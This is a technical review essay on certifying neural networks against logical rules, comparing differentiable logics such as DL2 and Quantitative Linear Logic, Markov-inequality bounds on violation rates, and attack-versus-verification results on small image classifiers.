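# Certifying neural networks whose logical rules are only approximately enforced

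## What it means to give a network a rule and to certify that it obeys

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Developers train it with an optimisation procedure that changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the right answers. Nobody writes down how the network should get from input to answer, but for many tasks people know something about the answers before training starts. For example, a traffic light does not show red and green at once, and a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Developers can write such knowledge as a logical rule, and then either train the network towards it or force the outputs to comply. Certifying the network is a separate task, which means giving people who did not build it, and who may have to trust it, grounds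 for believing a definite claim about how often it breaks the rule, if ever.

### Scores, thresholds and rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 rules for a dataset of driving videos, and one of the simplest is a good running example. Networks for this dataset take in video frames and draw boxes around the things they detect. For each box, they output a number between 0 and 1 for each of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". This number is treated as the probability that the label applies. Here, r is the number for "red traffic light" and g is the number for "green traffic light".

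A car needs a decision, so the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the system reports every label whose number exceeds it. With r = 0.9 for red and g = 0.2 for green, it reports only red. With r = 0.8 and g = 0.6, it reports both. The design allows this because each label has its own number and the numbers need not add up to one.

The rule is "not both red and green", or equivalently "not red, or not green". A violation is an input on which the network's final output, after thresholding, makes the rule false. Scores of r = 0.8 for red and g = 0.6 for green violate the rule at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, so any claim about violations concerns the network together with its threshold. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a violation by one model, which labels a traffic light red in one video frame and both red and green in the next.

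Anyone with the list of reported labels can check the red/green rule without seeing the video, but other rules link the output to the input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and they output either advice to turn or "clear of conflict" (no alert). One rule requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is sufficiently far away. A checker can't tell from the advice alone whether the network obeyed this rule, because "clear of conflict" is right when the intruder is distant but could be fatal when it is close. The checker also needs the sensor readings, and someone has to choose the distance that counts as "far away".

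Whether a rule varies with the input also limits the available tools. According to *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), the earlier method *MultiplexNet*, which builds rules into the network's architecture, can embed only rules that are the same for every input. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a network layer for rules that vary with the input, but each rule must be affine, meaning it limits a weighted sum of the outputs.

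### Soft and hard enforcement

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the examples. Soft enforcement adds a logical penalty to the loss, which grows as the outputs move away from satisfying the rule. To compute the penalty, developers use a differentiable logic, which translates "and", "or" and "not" into smooth arithmetic. In one common translation, "red and green" becomes the product r × g, which is also the penalty for our rule. A popular alternative, the semantic loss, takes the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to combinations of labels that obey the rule. If the two labels are independent, that is −log(1 − r × g). *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares the semantic loss with a hard method. With either penalty, the developer chooses a weight that sets how much the rule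 counts relative to the examples. Such penalties suit almost any network and any domain, which explains much of their appeal, but they affect the network only during training. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, points out that minimising a mixture of data and rules does not guarantee the rules. Even when the average penalty is very small, the network can still violate the rule on some inputs.

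Hard enforcement acts on the output itself so that it cannot violate the rules. One way is to correct the output afterwards. Giunchiglia and colleagues passed the labels in ROAD-R to a solver, which searched for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would satisfy all 243 rules. In our example, the solver has to drop one of two labels. If the penalty for dropping a label depends on the network's score for it, and the network has been equally reliable on both colours, dropping green at 0.6 carries a smaller penalty than dropping red at 0.8. The correction then moves green just below the threshold, to 0.499. Another way is to build the restriction into a last layer, which is already active while the network trains. *Casper* (2026) takes the output variables one after another and projects each onto the region that the rules permit, so that the most probable values always comply.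 In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle nonlinear constraints by repeated small adjustments. They prove compliance to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than exact compliance everywhere. A corrected output can also obey the rule and still be wrong, as it would be here if the light was actually green.

### Why accuracy does not answer the question

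Developers usually describe a network by its average performance on a test set, but a high average does not guarantee that the network obeys a rule. In the 2023 manifesto, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained four kinds of model on health records from the UK Biobank to predict the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The rule is that predicted risk must not fall as the period lengthens. The neural networks broke it for more than 99% of patients, and the random forests, an older method that averages many decision trees, for about 20%. The random forests were among the most obedient of the four models, yet they performed worst on the five-year prediction.

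An average also depends on the inputs it is taken over. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that SATNet, a network that learns to solve Sudoku puzzles, had an accuracy of 98.3% on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and 3.2% on puzzles with 17 to 34. Researchers call this kind of change in the inputs, with the rules of Sudoku staying the same, distribution shift.

Their more basic complaint, which holds even without any shift, is that accuracy describes a collection of outputs, while the person in the car depends on one of them. Knowing that a network is right 99.9% of the time does not help to identify the other 0.1%. The network's own scores are a poor guide, since networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. The person needs a claim definite enough to be false, with the rule, the inputs and the number of allowed exceptions all specified. They can then ask whether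 the claim covers their own situation, and if a violation occurs that the claim rules out, it will show that the developer got something wrong.

### What a certificate may claim

A certificate is evidence that someone other than the developer can check, and it supports a stated claim about rule violations. The claim can take three quite different forms.

Certifying that a network obeys a rule can mean proving that its output satisfies the rule for every input x in a stated set X. For the aircraft networks, X might contain every combination of speeds, angles and distances in which the intruder is beyond a given range. A single counterexample in X refutes the claim, however rare it would be in flight. The claim does not cover inputs outside X.

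One kind of certificate states that an input drawn from a distribution D violates the rule with probability at most δ, where D describes which inputs occur and how often. This allows exceptions, and how much they matter in practice depends on how often the system runs. If the red/green rule fails on one frame in 10,000 and a camera delivers 30 frames a second with a traffic light always in view, a violation occurs every five and a half minutes on average. The certificate also stops applying if the inputs no longer follow D.

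A certificate can cover a single output. If the system reports "red" and not "green", a checker can confirm that this report satisfies the rule, but that check does not show whether the report for the next frame will satisfy it.

For inputs from X, the first claim is the strongest of the three, because it covers every individual output and implies a violation rate of zero for every distribution confined to X. A low violation rate does not establish whether any particular output obeys the rule. If a system checks every output before release and substitutes a safe one whenever the check fails, the whole system never violates the rule on any input, however often the network inside it does. Kong and colleagues prove a result of this form for their own design. Such a result does not show that the network itself obeys the rule, so a certificate would mislead if it did not distinguish the network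 from the system.

Researchers use "certified" in different senses. Kong and colleagues reserve it for systems in which every output passes a symbolic check before it reaches the user. In the Dagstuhl report, the computer scientist Anna Lukina uses it for proven bounds on probabilities. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet had to tag the evidence in each paper as measured, formal or merely claimed.

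### Testing, attack and proof

Testing on samples gives the weakest evidence that no input in a set leads to a violation. The developer runs the network on a few thousand frames and counts the violations, but this misses any violation on inputs outside the sample. If the network breaks the rule on one frame in a thousand, a test on a thousand independent frames still has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no violation.

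An adversarial attack searches for inputs that violate the rule. An optimiser starts from a test image and changes its pixels step by step, within a small permitted distance, in whatever direction raises the logical penalty. If it finds a violation, the universal claim is false and the developer has a counterexample. If it finds none, there may be no violation nearby, or the optimiser may have missed one. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, stress that an attack therefore always gives an optimistic estimate of how well the network obeys the rule.

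Formal verification determines whether any input in the set makes the rule false. It produces either a proof that none does or a counterexample. Katz and colleagues did this for networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Their algorithm avoids splitting most units into cases, and they used it to prove several rules for the aircraft networks.

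One experiment by Flinkow and colleagues shows how far attack and proof can diverge. They trained small networks to read the visible faces of a die, with a rule similar to the red/green one, that the network must report exactly one of two opposite faces. The rule had to hold for each test image and for all slight alterations of it. For networks trained with the product translation, the attack found no violation on 92.2% of the images. On a random subset of the test images, the verifier proved the rule for only 3.4%, ran out of its 30 seconds on another 10.3%, and found a counterexample for the remaining 86% or so. A likely reason for the gap is that the penalty under this translation goes flat once an output satisfies the rule, which leaves a gradient-based optimiser with no slope to follow. With the logic that the team designed to avoid flat regions, the gap was smaller. The attack found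 no violation on 51.5% of the images, and the verifier proved the rule for 14.7%. In both cases, the attack alone would have given a badly inflated estimate of how often the networks obey the rule. These are toy networks, and the gap may well differ on larger ones.

A verifier that times out does not establish whether the network obeys the rule, and a proof covers only the stated rule on the stated set of inputs. That set is hard to specify for camera images, because nobody has a formula for "every image of a traffic light". Verifiers of image networks therefore tend to check small neighbourhoods of particular images and leave the images in between unchecked. The Dagstuhl participants added that current tools do not scale to very deep networks and that research has concentrated on a narrow range of properties.

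The ranking of the three holds for claims about every input in a set, but not for claims about a rate. For a rate, a random sample from D is the right kind of evidence, and a failed attack is nearly useless because an optimiser does not draw its inputs from D.

### Three answers

Researchers who want more than soft enforcement offers have taken three approaches. One is to prove, after training, that the network obeys the rule. Katz and colleagues take this approach, as do Flinkow and colleagues, who favour a loop of training with the rule as a penalty, trying to verify the same rule, and retraining if the proof fails. This suits industries whose regulators already expect some formal specification and verification of critical systems.

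Others accept that violations may occur and try to bound their probability. In a talk included in the report by Belle and colleagues, Lukina describes such work, done with Grigory Neustroev and Mirco Giacobbe, on physical systems that evolve partly at random. Their method combines learning with symbolic reasoning to prove a bound on the probability that such a system will, for instance, stay out of a forbidden region.

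A third group leaves the network unproven and guarantees each output by other means. The hard layers described above do this, as do runtime monitors, which are separate components that check every output during use. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, similar filters called shields block disallowed actions. Kong and colleagues make the most forceful case for this approach, but only where developers can state the rules, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. The red/green rule seems to meet all three conditions. But their design also needs a fallback for outputs that fail the check. In Sudoku, a conventional solver can find the correct grid. When a network reports red and green together, the system must drop at least one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which.

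## Why a small training penalty says little about violations

A small average logical penalty limits the violation rate for some translations of a rule, but the limit is far too loose for the rates that matter in a car or an aircraft. For other translations, it sets no limit. Developers already track the penalty during training, and it takes little compute, but it is too weak as evidence for soft enforcement to replace proofs and runtime monitors.

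### The training objective

In its simplest form, training with a rule means finding the network weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

prediction loss + λ × logical penalty,

where λ is the weight that the developer gives to the rule. Flinkow and colleagues use a stricter version. For each training image they take the largest penalty anywhere in a small cube around it, which contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most ε. Nobody can compute that maximum cheaply, so an adversarial attack searches for it, and the optimiser then changes the weights to lower the penalty at the point that the attack found.

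The optimiser uses gradients, which list how fast the loss changes with each weight. Flinkow and colleagues keep resetting λ so that the gradient from the rule is always half as long as the gradient from the data. This allows a fair comparison of logics whose penalties have different scales. But once the network fits the data well and the data gradient shrinks, the rule gradient shrinks with it, however many violations remain.

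### Six translations of one rule

Fuzzy logics give every statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so the scores r and g can serve as the truth values of "red" and "green". The logics differ mainly in how they compute "and". Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two values, product logic multiplies them, and Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0. Our rule forbids "red and green", so the penalty is the truth value of that statement.

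This assumes that the negation of a statement with value a has the value 1 − a. The textbook negation for Gödel and product logic instead gives 1 if a is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. With that negation, almost every output would get the maximum penalty and the optimiser would have no gradient to follow. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) includes the textbook negation in its comparison, while *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 − a for Gödel logic.

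Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 in 2019 specifically for training networks. Its basic statements are comparisons between numbers. The penalty for "a is at most b" is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. "And" adds penalties and "or" multiplies them. In DL2 our rule becomes "r is at most 0.5, or g is at most 0.5", and the penalty is the product of the amounts by which r and g exceed 0.5.

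Xu and colleagues proposed the semantic loss, described earlier, in 2018. The table below again treats the two labels as independent.

The newest of the six is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from Capucci, Flinkow, Komendantskaya and others. Its values run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with negative numbers for true statements and positive numbers for false ones. To apply it to our rule, we can measure "not red" by the log-odds of red, u = log(r/(1 − r)), which is positive when r is above 0.5, and "not green" by the corresponding number v. The penalty for "not red, or not green" is then

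−(1/p) × log(e^(−pu) + e^(−pv)).

As the hardness p grows, the formula approaches the smaller of u and v, which is positive exactly when both scores exceed 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 for both colours break the rule, because the system reports both. Scores of 0.99 for red and 0.49 for green obey it, because the system reports only red. The last column gives the highest violation rate compatible with a mean penalty of m, as the Markov argument below explains.

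| Translation | Penalty | (0.51, 0.51), breaks the rule | (0.99, 0.49), obeys it | Limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(r, g) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2m |
| Łukasiewicz | max(r + g − 1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.48 | none |
| Product | r × g | 0.26 | 0.49 | 4m |
| Semantic loss | −log(1 − r × g) | 0.30 | 0.66 | about 3.5m |
| DL2 | max(r − 0.5, 0) × max(g − 0.5, 0) | 0.0001 | 0 | none |
| QLL, p = 5 | formula above | −0.10 | −0.04 | none |

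Under the product translation, the output that obeys the rule gets nearly twice the penalty of the output that breaks it, so an optimiser that could improve only one of them would reduce the penalty more by changing the one that already obeys. Łukasiewicz logic also penalises the obeying output more, as does the semantic loss, which rises and falls with the product penalty. QLL at p = 5 also ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, and it gives both of them negative values, as if both obeyed the rule. It ranks them correctly once p exceeds about 9, but the value for the violation becomes positive only once p exceeds about 17.

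Gödel logic always separates the two cases, because the smaller score exceeds 0.5 exactly when both do. However, its gradient acts only on the smaller score. If the scores are 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, the minimum is 0.6, and lowering red to 0.7 would not change it, so the penalty pushes green down and has no effect on red. If the light is really green, this is the wrong score to lower, and only the prediction loss can correct red. Under the product, the slope is 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green, so the penalty pushes both scores down.

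DL2 also ranks the outputs correctly, but its penalty is almost flat when both scores are just above 0.5. At (0.51, 0.51) the slope in each direction is only 0.01, and it is zero once either score falls to 0.5. Training therefore does little to move such an output well clear of the threshold.

### Why no connective has every desirable property

Careful design would not eliminate all of these defects. In 2020 Varnai and Dimarogonas, studying robots that learn tasks with timing requirements, proved that no way of combining two real numbers has all of the following properties.

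- It is idempotent, which means that combining a with itself gives a. Stating a rule twice then has the same effect as stating it once.
- It is associative, so that (a and b) and c has the same value as a and (b and c). The grouping of a long list of rules then makes no difference.
- It is shadow-lifting, which means that improving either part always improves the whole. The minimum fails here, because the smaller value puts the larger one in its shadow.

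Flinkow and colleagues define shadow-lifting as being differentiable and strictly increasing in each part, which makes the proof short. Let a∘b be the combination of a and b. If the operation is associative and idempotent, then a∘(a∘b) = (a∘a)∘b = a∘b, so combining a with a∘b gives the same result as combining a with b. But when a is fixed, a strictly increasing operation gives different results for different second inputs, so a∘b must equal b. The same argument starting with (a∘b)∘b shows that a∘b must equal a. So a = b for any two numbers, which is impossible. Affeldt and colleagues use a weaker definition that applies only to the slope at points where the other parts all have the same value, and this proof does not cover it.

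By the theorem, every "and" must lack idempotence, associativity or shadow-lifting. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting. Product logic lacks idempotence, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, and so does DL2, where stating a rule twice doubles its penalty. Varnai and Dimarogonas chose to give up associativity in their own connective. Łukasiewicz logic lacks both idempotence and shadow-lifting, one more property than the theorem requires. Affeldt and colleagues compared these logics in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and filled in missing parts of the published proofs about shadow-lifting. None of the logics had all the properties on their list, which also included the existence of a sound proof system.

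QLL is not idempotent, since combining any value with itself shifts it by (log 2)/p, which shrinks as p grows. In return, every part keeps a positive slope, though how much this helps depends on p. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the odds of red are 9 to 1 and the odds of green are 1.5 to 1. At p = 1, red receives about 14% of the push and green the rest. At p = 5, red receives about one part in 7,800. Red's share is still positive, as the theory predicts, but in practice the result hardly differs from that of Gödel logic. A developer who raises p to get the ranking right loses most of the benefit of shadow-lifting.

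The theorem does not apply to the semantic loss because this loss does not combine the values of the parts. It depends only on which combinations of labels the rules allow, so stating a rule twice does not change it. However, it is hard to compute, because the probability that the rules hold is in principle a sum over all permitted combinations, and the 41 labels of the driving dataset have about 2.2 trillion combinations in total.

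### What a small average does bound

A small penalty is not worthless, and for the product translation it is easy to work out what it is worth. A violation at threshold 0.5 needs both scores to exceed 0.5, so the product must exceed 0.25. Let V be the violation rate and m the mean penalty, both over the inputs met in use. Each violation contributes more than 0.25 to the average and the other inputs contribute at least zero, so m is at least 0.25 × V. Therefore

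V ≤ 4m.

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which uses the mean of a nonnegative quantity to bound how often it can be large. With a threshold t instead of 0.5, the bound is m/t², or about 2m for t = 0.7.

The factor of 4 is the best possible without more information about the network. If a network scores both colours 0.501 on a small share of frames and close to zero on the rest, the limit is almost exact. With a mean penalty of 0.01, up to 4% of frames may violate the rule, which at 30 frames a second is more than one violation per second. The same mean can also occur with no violations, for example if red is close to 1 and green is 0.01 on every frame.

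Suppose the developer wants to show that the violation rate is at most one in a billion. The mean penalty must then be below 0.00000000025. When the light is red and the network is nearly certain of it, the penalty roughly equals the score for green, so that score would have to average less than 0.00000000025 too. A network that gives green a score of 0.001 on every such frame never breaks the rule, but Markov's inequality only guarantees a violation rate of at most 0.4%, because nearly all of the penalty comes from frames without a violation.

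Anyone who has the frames needed to estimate the mean penalty can also count the violations on those frames, and the share of violations estimates the violation rate directly. The mean penalty is at best indirect evidence of that rate.

For DL2 and Łukasiewicz logic, no fixed multiple of the mean penalty limits the violation rate, because violations just over the threshold can have penalties arbitrarily close to zero. If a network gives both colours 0.501 on every frame, it violates the rule every time, but its mean penalty is only 0.002 in Łukasiewicz logic and one in a million in DL2. A developer can fix this by training with a stricter rule. If the DL2 penalty is based on a rule that at least one of the scores must be at most 0.4, every violation of the original rule has a penalty above 0.01, so the violation rate is at most 100 times the mean of this new penalty.

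QLL has a different problem because its penalties can be negative, so frames that comfortably obey the rule can offset frames that break it. If 99 frames have a penalty of −5 and one has a penalty of 5, the mean is −4.9 even though 1% of frames break the rule. Markov's inequality applies to the exponential of the penalty, which is never negative, but the training objective contains the mean of the penalty itself.

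### Training frames and the frames met in use

The inequality V ≤ 4m holds when m is the true mean penalty over the inputs the network meets in use, which developers do not know. They have only the average over the training set, which is biased downwards because training adjusts the weights to make it small. A network with enough weights can have a penalty close to zero on the training frames and still break the rule on others.

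A fresh test set removes this bias, but a mean penalty measured on it can miss rare violations, just as a count can. If the rule fails on one frame in ten million and the penalty is practically zero on the rest, a test on a million frames will probably give a mean of practically zero. Yet the violation rate is a hundred times the target of one in a billion. Real test sets are often much smaller. Flinkow and colleagues had 68 test images for their dice experiment, so a single violation would be 1.5% of the set. The mean also changes if the inputs change after deployment.

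In some differentiable logics, "for every input" means only "for every input in a finite list", which may simply be the dataset. Ślusarz and colleagues criticise Logic Tensor Networks for this definition. A rule that is fully true in this sense may still be false for an input outside the list. They instead attach a probability distribution to each variable and interpret "for every input" through the point where the statement is least true. This definition is better, but finding that point is a hard problem.

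### Averages and worst cases

Even if we knew the true mean penalty, we would not know how large the worst violation is. If one frame in a million has scores of 0.99 for both colours, it adds less than one millionth to the mean penalty.

The stricter objective partly addresses this problem by searching for the largest penalty near each training image. It therefore penalizes violations on images outside the dataset, but only on those very close to training images. The search uses an attack that can miss the largest penalty, and putting such underestimates into Markov's inequality does not give a valid upper bound.

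The search can also go wrong when several rules are combined. Suppose that on one image, the product penalty for the first rule is 0.30, because both of its scores are about 0.55, and the penalty for the second rule is zero. On a nearby image, both penalties are 0.20. A search for the largest total penalty will choose the nearby image, with 0.40 against 0.30. But a rule can fail only if its penalty is at least 0.25, so neither rule fails on the nearby image, while the first rule fails on the original one. More generally, Ślusarz and colleagues note that searching for the worst input for two rules together is not equivalent to searching for the worst input for each rule separately, except in Gödel logic.

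### Many rules at once

Real specifications contain many rules, so the average penalty can be small even when the network always breaks one of them. Suppose a developer averages the penalty over all 243 rules of the driving dataset. The network gives red and green 0.51 each on every frame, so it always breaks the red/green rule, but it obeys the other 242 rules with penalties of practically zero. The average penalty is about 0.001.

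A claim about the whole specification is also harder to support than a claim about one rule, because the probability that a frame breaks at least one rule can be as large as the sum of the rules' violation rates. If all 243 rules were "not both" rules and the developer wanted a total violation rate of one in a billion, the mean penalty of each rule would have to be about one in a trillion.

The bound gets weaker as rules get longer. Suppose a rule requires every road user to have at least one of ten labels. The network breaks it when all ten scores are at or below 0.5. The product penalty multiplies the ten values of 1 minus the score, so a violation can have a penalty as low as (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. Markov's inequality then limits the violation rate to 1,024 times the mean penalty, compared with four times for a two-label rule.

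Joining the rules with "and" before computing the penalty also causes problems. If each of the 243 rules has a truth value of 0.99, product logic gives the whole specification a value of about 0.09. Łukasiewicz logic gives it exactly 0, and because small changes leave that value at 0, none of the rules produces a gradient. Gödel logic gives 0.99, but only the worst rule produces a gradient at each step. People who write hundreds of rules will also sometimes state the same requirement twice in different words. Product logic and DL2 are not idempotent, so the repetition unintentionally doubles that requirement's weight.

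### The pull of the data

The optimiser minimises the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty, and the penalty is usually not at its lowest where the sum is. For example, a network that cannot tell apart a set of blurred night-time frames must give them all the same scores. If 60% of the frames show a red light and 40% a green one, cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for labels, is lowest when the scores match those frequencies, at 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green. With these scores the system reports red and obeys the rule, but the product penalty is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). This penalty reflects real uncertainty about the colour of the light, not a fault in the network.

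Adding the penalty to the loss distorts the scores. With λ = 1, the minimum moves to scores of about 0.53 for red and 0.29 for green, and the penalty falls to 0.15. Once λ exceeds 1.6, the score for red drops below 0.5 and the system reports neither colour. At λ = 10, the scores are about 0.39 and 0.09. The penalty is only 0.03, and the network obeys the rule because it no longer reports the traffic light. The penalty on these frames is still more than a hundred million times the level needed to bound the violation rate at one in a billion with Markov's inequality.

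This example is deliberately simple, and other rules will interact with the data differently. A rule that at least one colour must be reported would prevent this escape. Measured losses of accuracy can be modest. When Flinkow and colleagues trained networks to keep clothing and footwear apart, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.4% with QLL at p = 1. But as long as the two terms conflict, the developer has to compromise between them, and a small λ can leave violations in place because removing them would reduce accuracy too much.

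### What the soundness theorems promise

Several differentiable logics come with theorems that connect the penalty to the rule, but these theorems don't guarantee that a trained network follows the rule. Fischer and colleagues proved that a formula in DL2 is true if and only if its penalty is exactly zero. Ślusarz and colleagues extended soundness, the half of this result that says a formula is true if its penalty is zero, to formulas that contain "for every" and "there is".

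Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that such a theorem is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. This is slightly too strong, since DL2's penalty can be exactly zero on a single frame, as it is for the scores 0.99 and 0.49. But the objection is right about the average over many frames and neighbourhoods, which is what developers look at. If that average is 0.0001, the theorem implies that the rule fails somewhere, but not how often.

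Soundness also doesn't rule out large penalties for true formulas. Ślusarz and colleagues show that Gödel logic is sound but not complete, so some true statements do not get the top value. Their example is "it is not the case that 5 is at most 3". The translation gives "5 is at most 3" a truth value of 0.75 because 5 and 3 are fairly close relative to their size. The negation, which is true, therefore gets only 0.25. They found no soundness proof for Łukasiewicz logic, and they report that the connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas is neither sound nor complete.

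For QLL, Flinkow and colleagues prove that in the limit where p is infinite and the connectives are the ordinary minimum and maximum, a rule is true exactly when its penalty is zero or less. This condition is more useful than DL2's because a whole range of values counts as success. But training uses a finite p, where the equivalence fails. At p = 5, for example, the scores (0.51, 0.51) break the rule but have a penalty of −0.10.

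Capucci and colleagues try to close this gap by changing what it means to satisfy a rule. In their theory, satisfaction comes in degrees. They prove, for every p, that the degree to which a network satisfies a rule at one input equals e^(−penalty), so each value of the loss has a logical meaning. They argue that an all-or-nothing verdict makes little sense when two networks behave almost identically but one falls just inside a limit and the other just outside.

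That argument is persuasive for rules about quantities, such as how far an output may move when the input changes slightly. It is less persuasive for our traffic light, where the system either reports both colours or does not, and the car acts on the report. By their measure at p = 5, where higher is better, the scores (0.51, 0.51) satisfy the rule to degree 1.10 and (0.99, 0.49) to degree 1.04, so the pair that violates the rule gets the higher degree. The theorem also covers only one input at a time. Capucci and colleagues say their current theory does not cover rules about every point in a continuous region, which include the usual robustness rules.

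Flinkow and colleagues state that they prove no bound linking the penalty measured at test time to satisfaction of the exact rule. For one frame and one "or", such a bound is easy to derive. The soft value is never more than (log 2)/p below the hard one, so at p = 5 any penalty below −0.139 guarantees that the system obeys the rule on that frame. Covering all the unevaluated images around that frame is harder. They note that such a bound would be valuable because verification takes much more computing time than training. In their experiments, training took less than four days of computing and verification took almost nine, even though the networks were tiny and the verifier examined only a sample of the test images.

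## How often trained networks break their rules

Logical penalties have made no measurable difference to violations in some experiments, but in others they have produced networks in which a verifier could find no violations. The outcome depends on the rule and on how it is translated into a penalty. The reported frequency of violations also depends heavily on how the experimenters looked for them.

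### Attack and proof on the same networks

Flinkow and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained small image networks with seven logics, then both attacked and verified the networks. Besides the photographs of dice, they used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes and shoes), each of which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. The networks had two convolutional layers with only four and eight channels, because the verifier could not have handled larger networks. For each combination of rule and logic that they tested, they trained five networks from different random seeds and averaged the results.

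Their rules include these four:

- Clothing/footwear: if the picture shows a piece of clothing, its true label must score at least as high as every footwear label, and vice versa. Mistaking a shirt for a coat does not break this rule.
- Top digit: the true digit must have the highest score.
- Not both: the network must not report two opposite faces of a die. This has the same form as the red/green rule.
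- Score floor: the score of the true label must be at least a fixed number, which is 0.7 for the digits.

Each rule had to hold throughout a small cube around each test image. The attack searched the cube in 20 or 30 gradient steps with two or three restarts. The verifier, Marabou, then ran on a random subset of the test images for up to 30 seconds each. The team did not test the fuzzy logics on the clothing/footwear and score-floor rules. The table gives the percentage of images, averaged over the five networks.

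| Rule | Logic used in training | No violation found by attack with the same logic | No violation found by attack with QLL | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear | none | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 2.0 |
| Top digit | none | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
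| | QLL, p = 5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Not both (dice) | none | – | 56.5 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| | Product | 96.8 | 57.6 | 12.9 | 4.4 |
| | QLL, p = 2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 1.2 |
| Score floor (digits) | none | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |

When a network was trained with DL2 on the clothing/footwear rule, the matching attack found no violation near 99.8% of the images. But Marabou proved the rule for only 31.0%, found a counterexample for about 32%, and left the rest unresolved. The results were worse for the top-digit rule under Gödel logic. The attack found no violation near 94.7% of the images, but Marabou proved the rule for none of them and found a counterexample for more than 99%.

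These percentages count images with at least one violation somewhere in the surrounding cube, however small the region where it occurs, so they are not violation rates. At random points in the cubes, even the networks trained without the clothing/footwear rule obeyed it 99.9% of the time, although Marabou found a violation near about 79% of the images it examined. The networks therefore look very reliable if the concern is random camera noise, but very unreliable if the claim has to cover every input in the cube.

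### Why the attack finds so little

The attack follows the gradient of a penalty, and some penalties have zero gradient where the rule holds. Suppose a picture of a shirt gets a score of 4 for "shirt" and 1 for "sandal". The DL2 penalty is zero because "sandal" does not exceed "shirt". Changing a pixel so that "sandal" rises to 1.1 brings the network closer to a violation, but the penalty is still zero. The gradient therefore gives the attack no direction to follow unless it starts from a point that already breaks the rule.

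QLL uses the plain difference, which is −3 before the change and −2.9 after it, so an attack can keep increasing it until it becomes positive. The logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, which Flinkow and colleagues call STL, treats comparisons the same way. The fuzzy logics resemble DL2 here, because they express a comparison as an implication whose truth value is exactly 1 wherever the comparison holds.

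The two attack columns cover the same networks. Switching the attack to the QLL penalty cut the share of images that survived from 99.8% to 61.8% for DL2 on clothing/footwear, and from 94.7% to 0.3% for Gödel logic on the digits. A developer who reuses the training penalty for the attack therefore gets a test with the same weakness as the training.

Training also suffers, because the optimiser has nothing to correct when the attack returns a point with zero penalty. On the not-both rule, networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic had the same average accuracy (83.8%), proved share (12.4%) and spread between seeds as networks trained with no rule. The most likely explanation is that these two penalties barely changed the weights, if at all.

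The score-floor rule gives the clearest evidence about flat regions because it contains no "and" or "or". DL2, STL and QLL all measure how far the score falls short of the floor, but DL2 stops at zero once the score reaches it. Marabou proved the rule for 24.2% of the digits with DL2 and for 93.4% with either STL or QLL. For rules with connectives, Flinkow and colleagues say their results cannot separate the effect of the range of values from the effect of how closely a logic approximates the minimum and maximum.

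Even a better attack can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove that the rule holds. For the DL2 networks on clothing/footwear, the QLL attack found no violation near 61.8% of the images, and Marabou proved the rule for 31.0% of the subset it was run on. The true share of images for which the rule holds is probably between those figures, but the time-outs make it impossible to say where.

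### What a good penalty can do

The same experiments also provide the best evidence for soft enforcement. On the not-both rule, QLL at p = 2 raised the proved share from 12.4% to 82.9% with no loss of accuracy (84.1%, against 83.8% without the rule). STL reached 82.4% in one setting, so the gain isn't limited to QLL. On clothing/footwear, QLL raised the proved share from 19.0% to 97.4% but lowered accuracy, as described earlier. The 97.4% figure is the best of four settings of p, and the other three gave between 87% and 91%.

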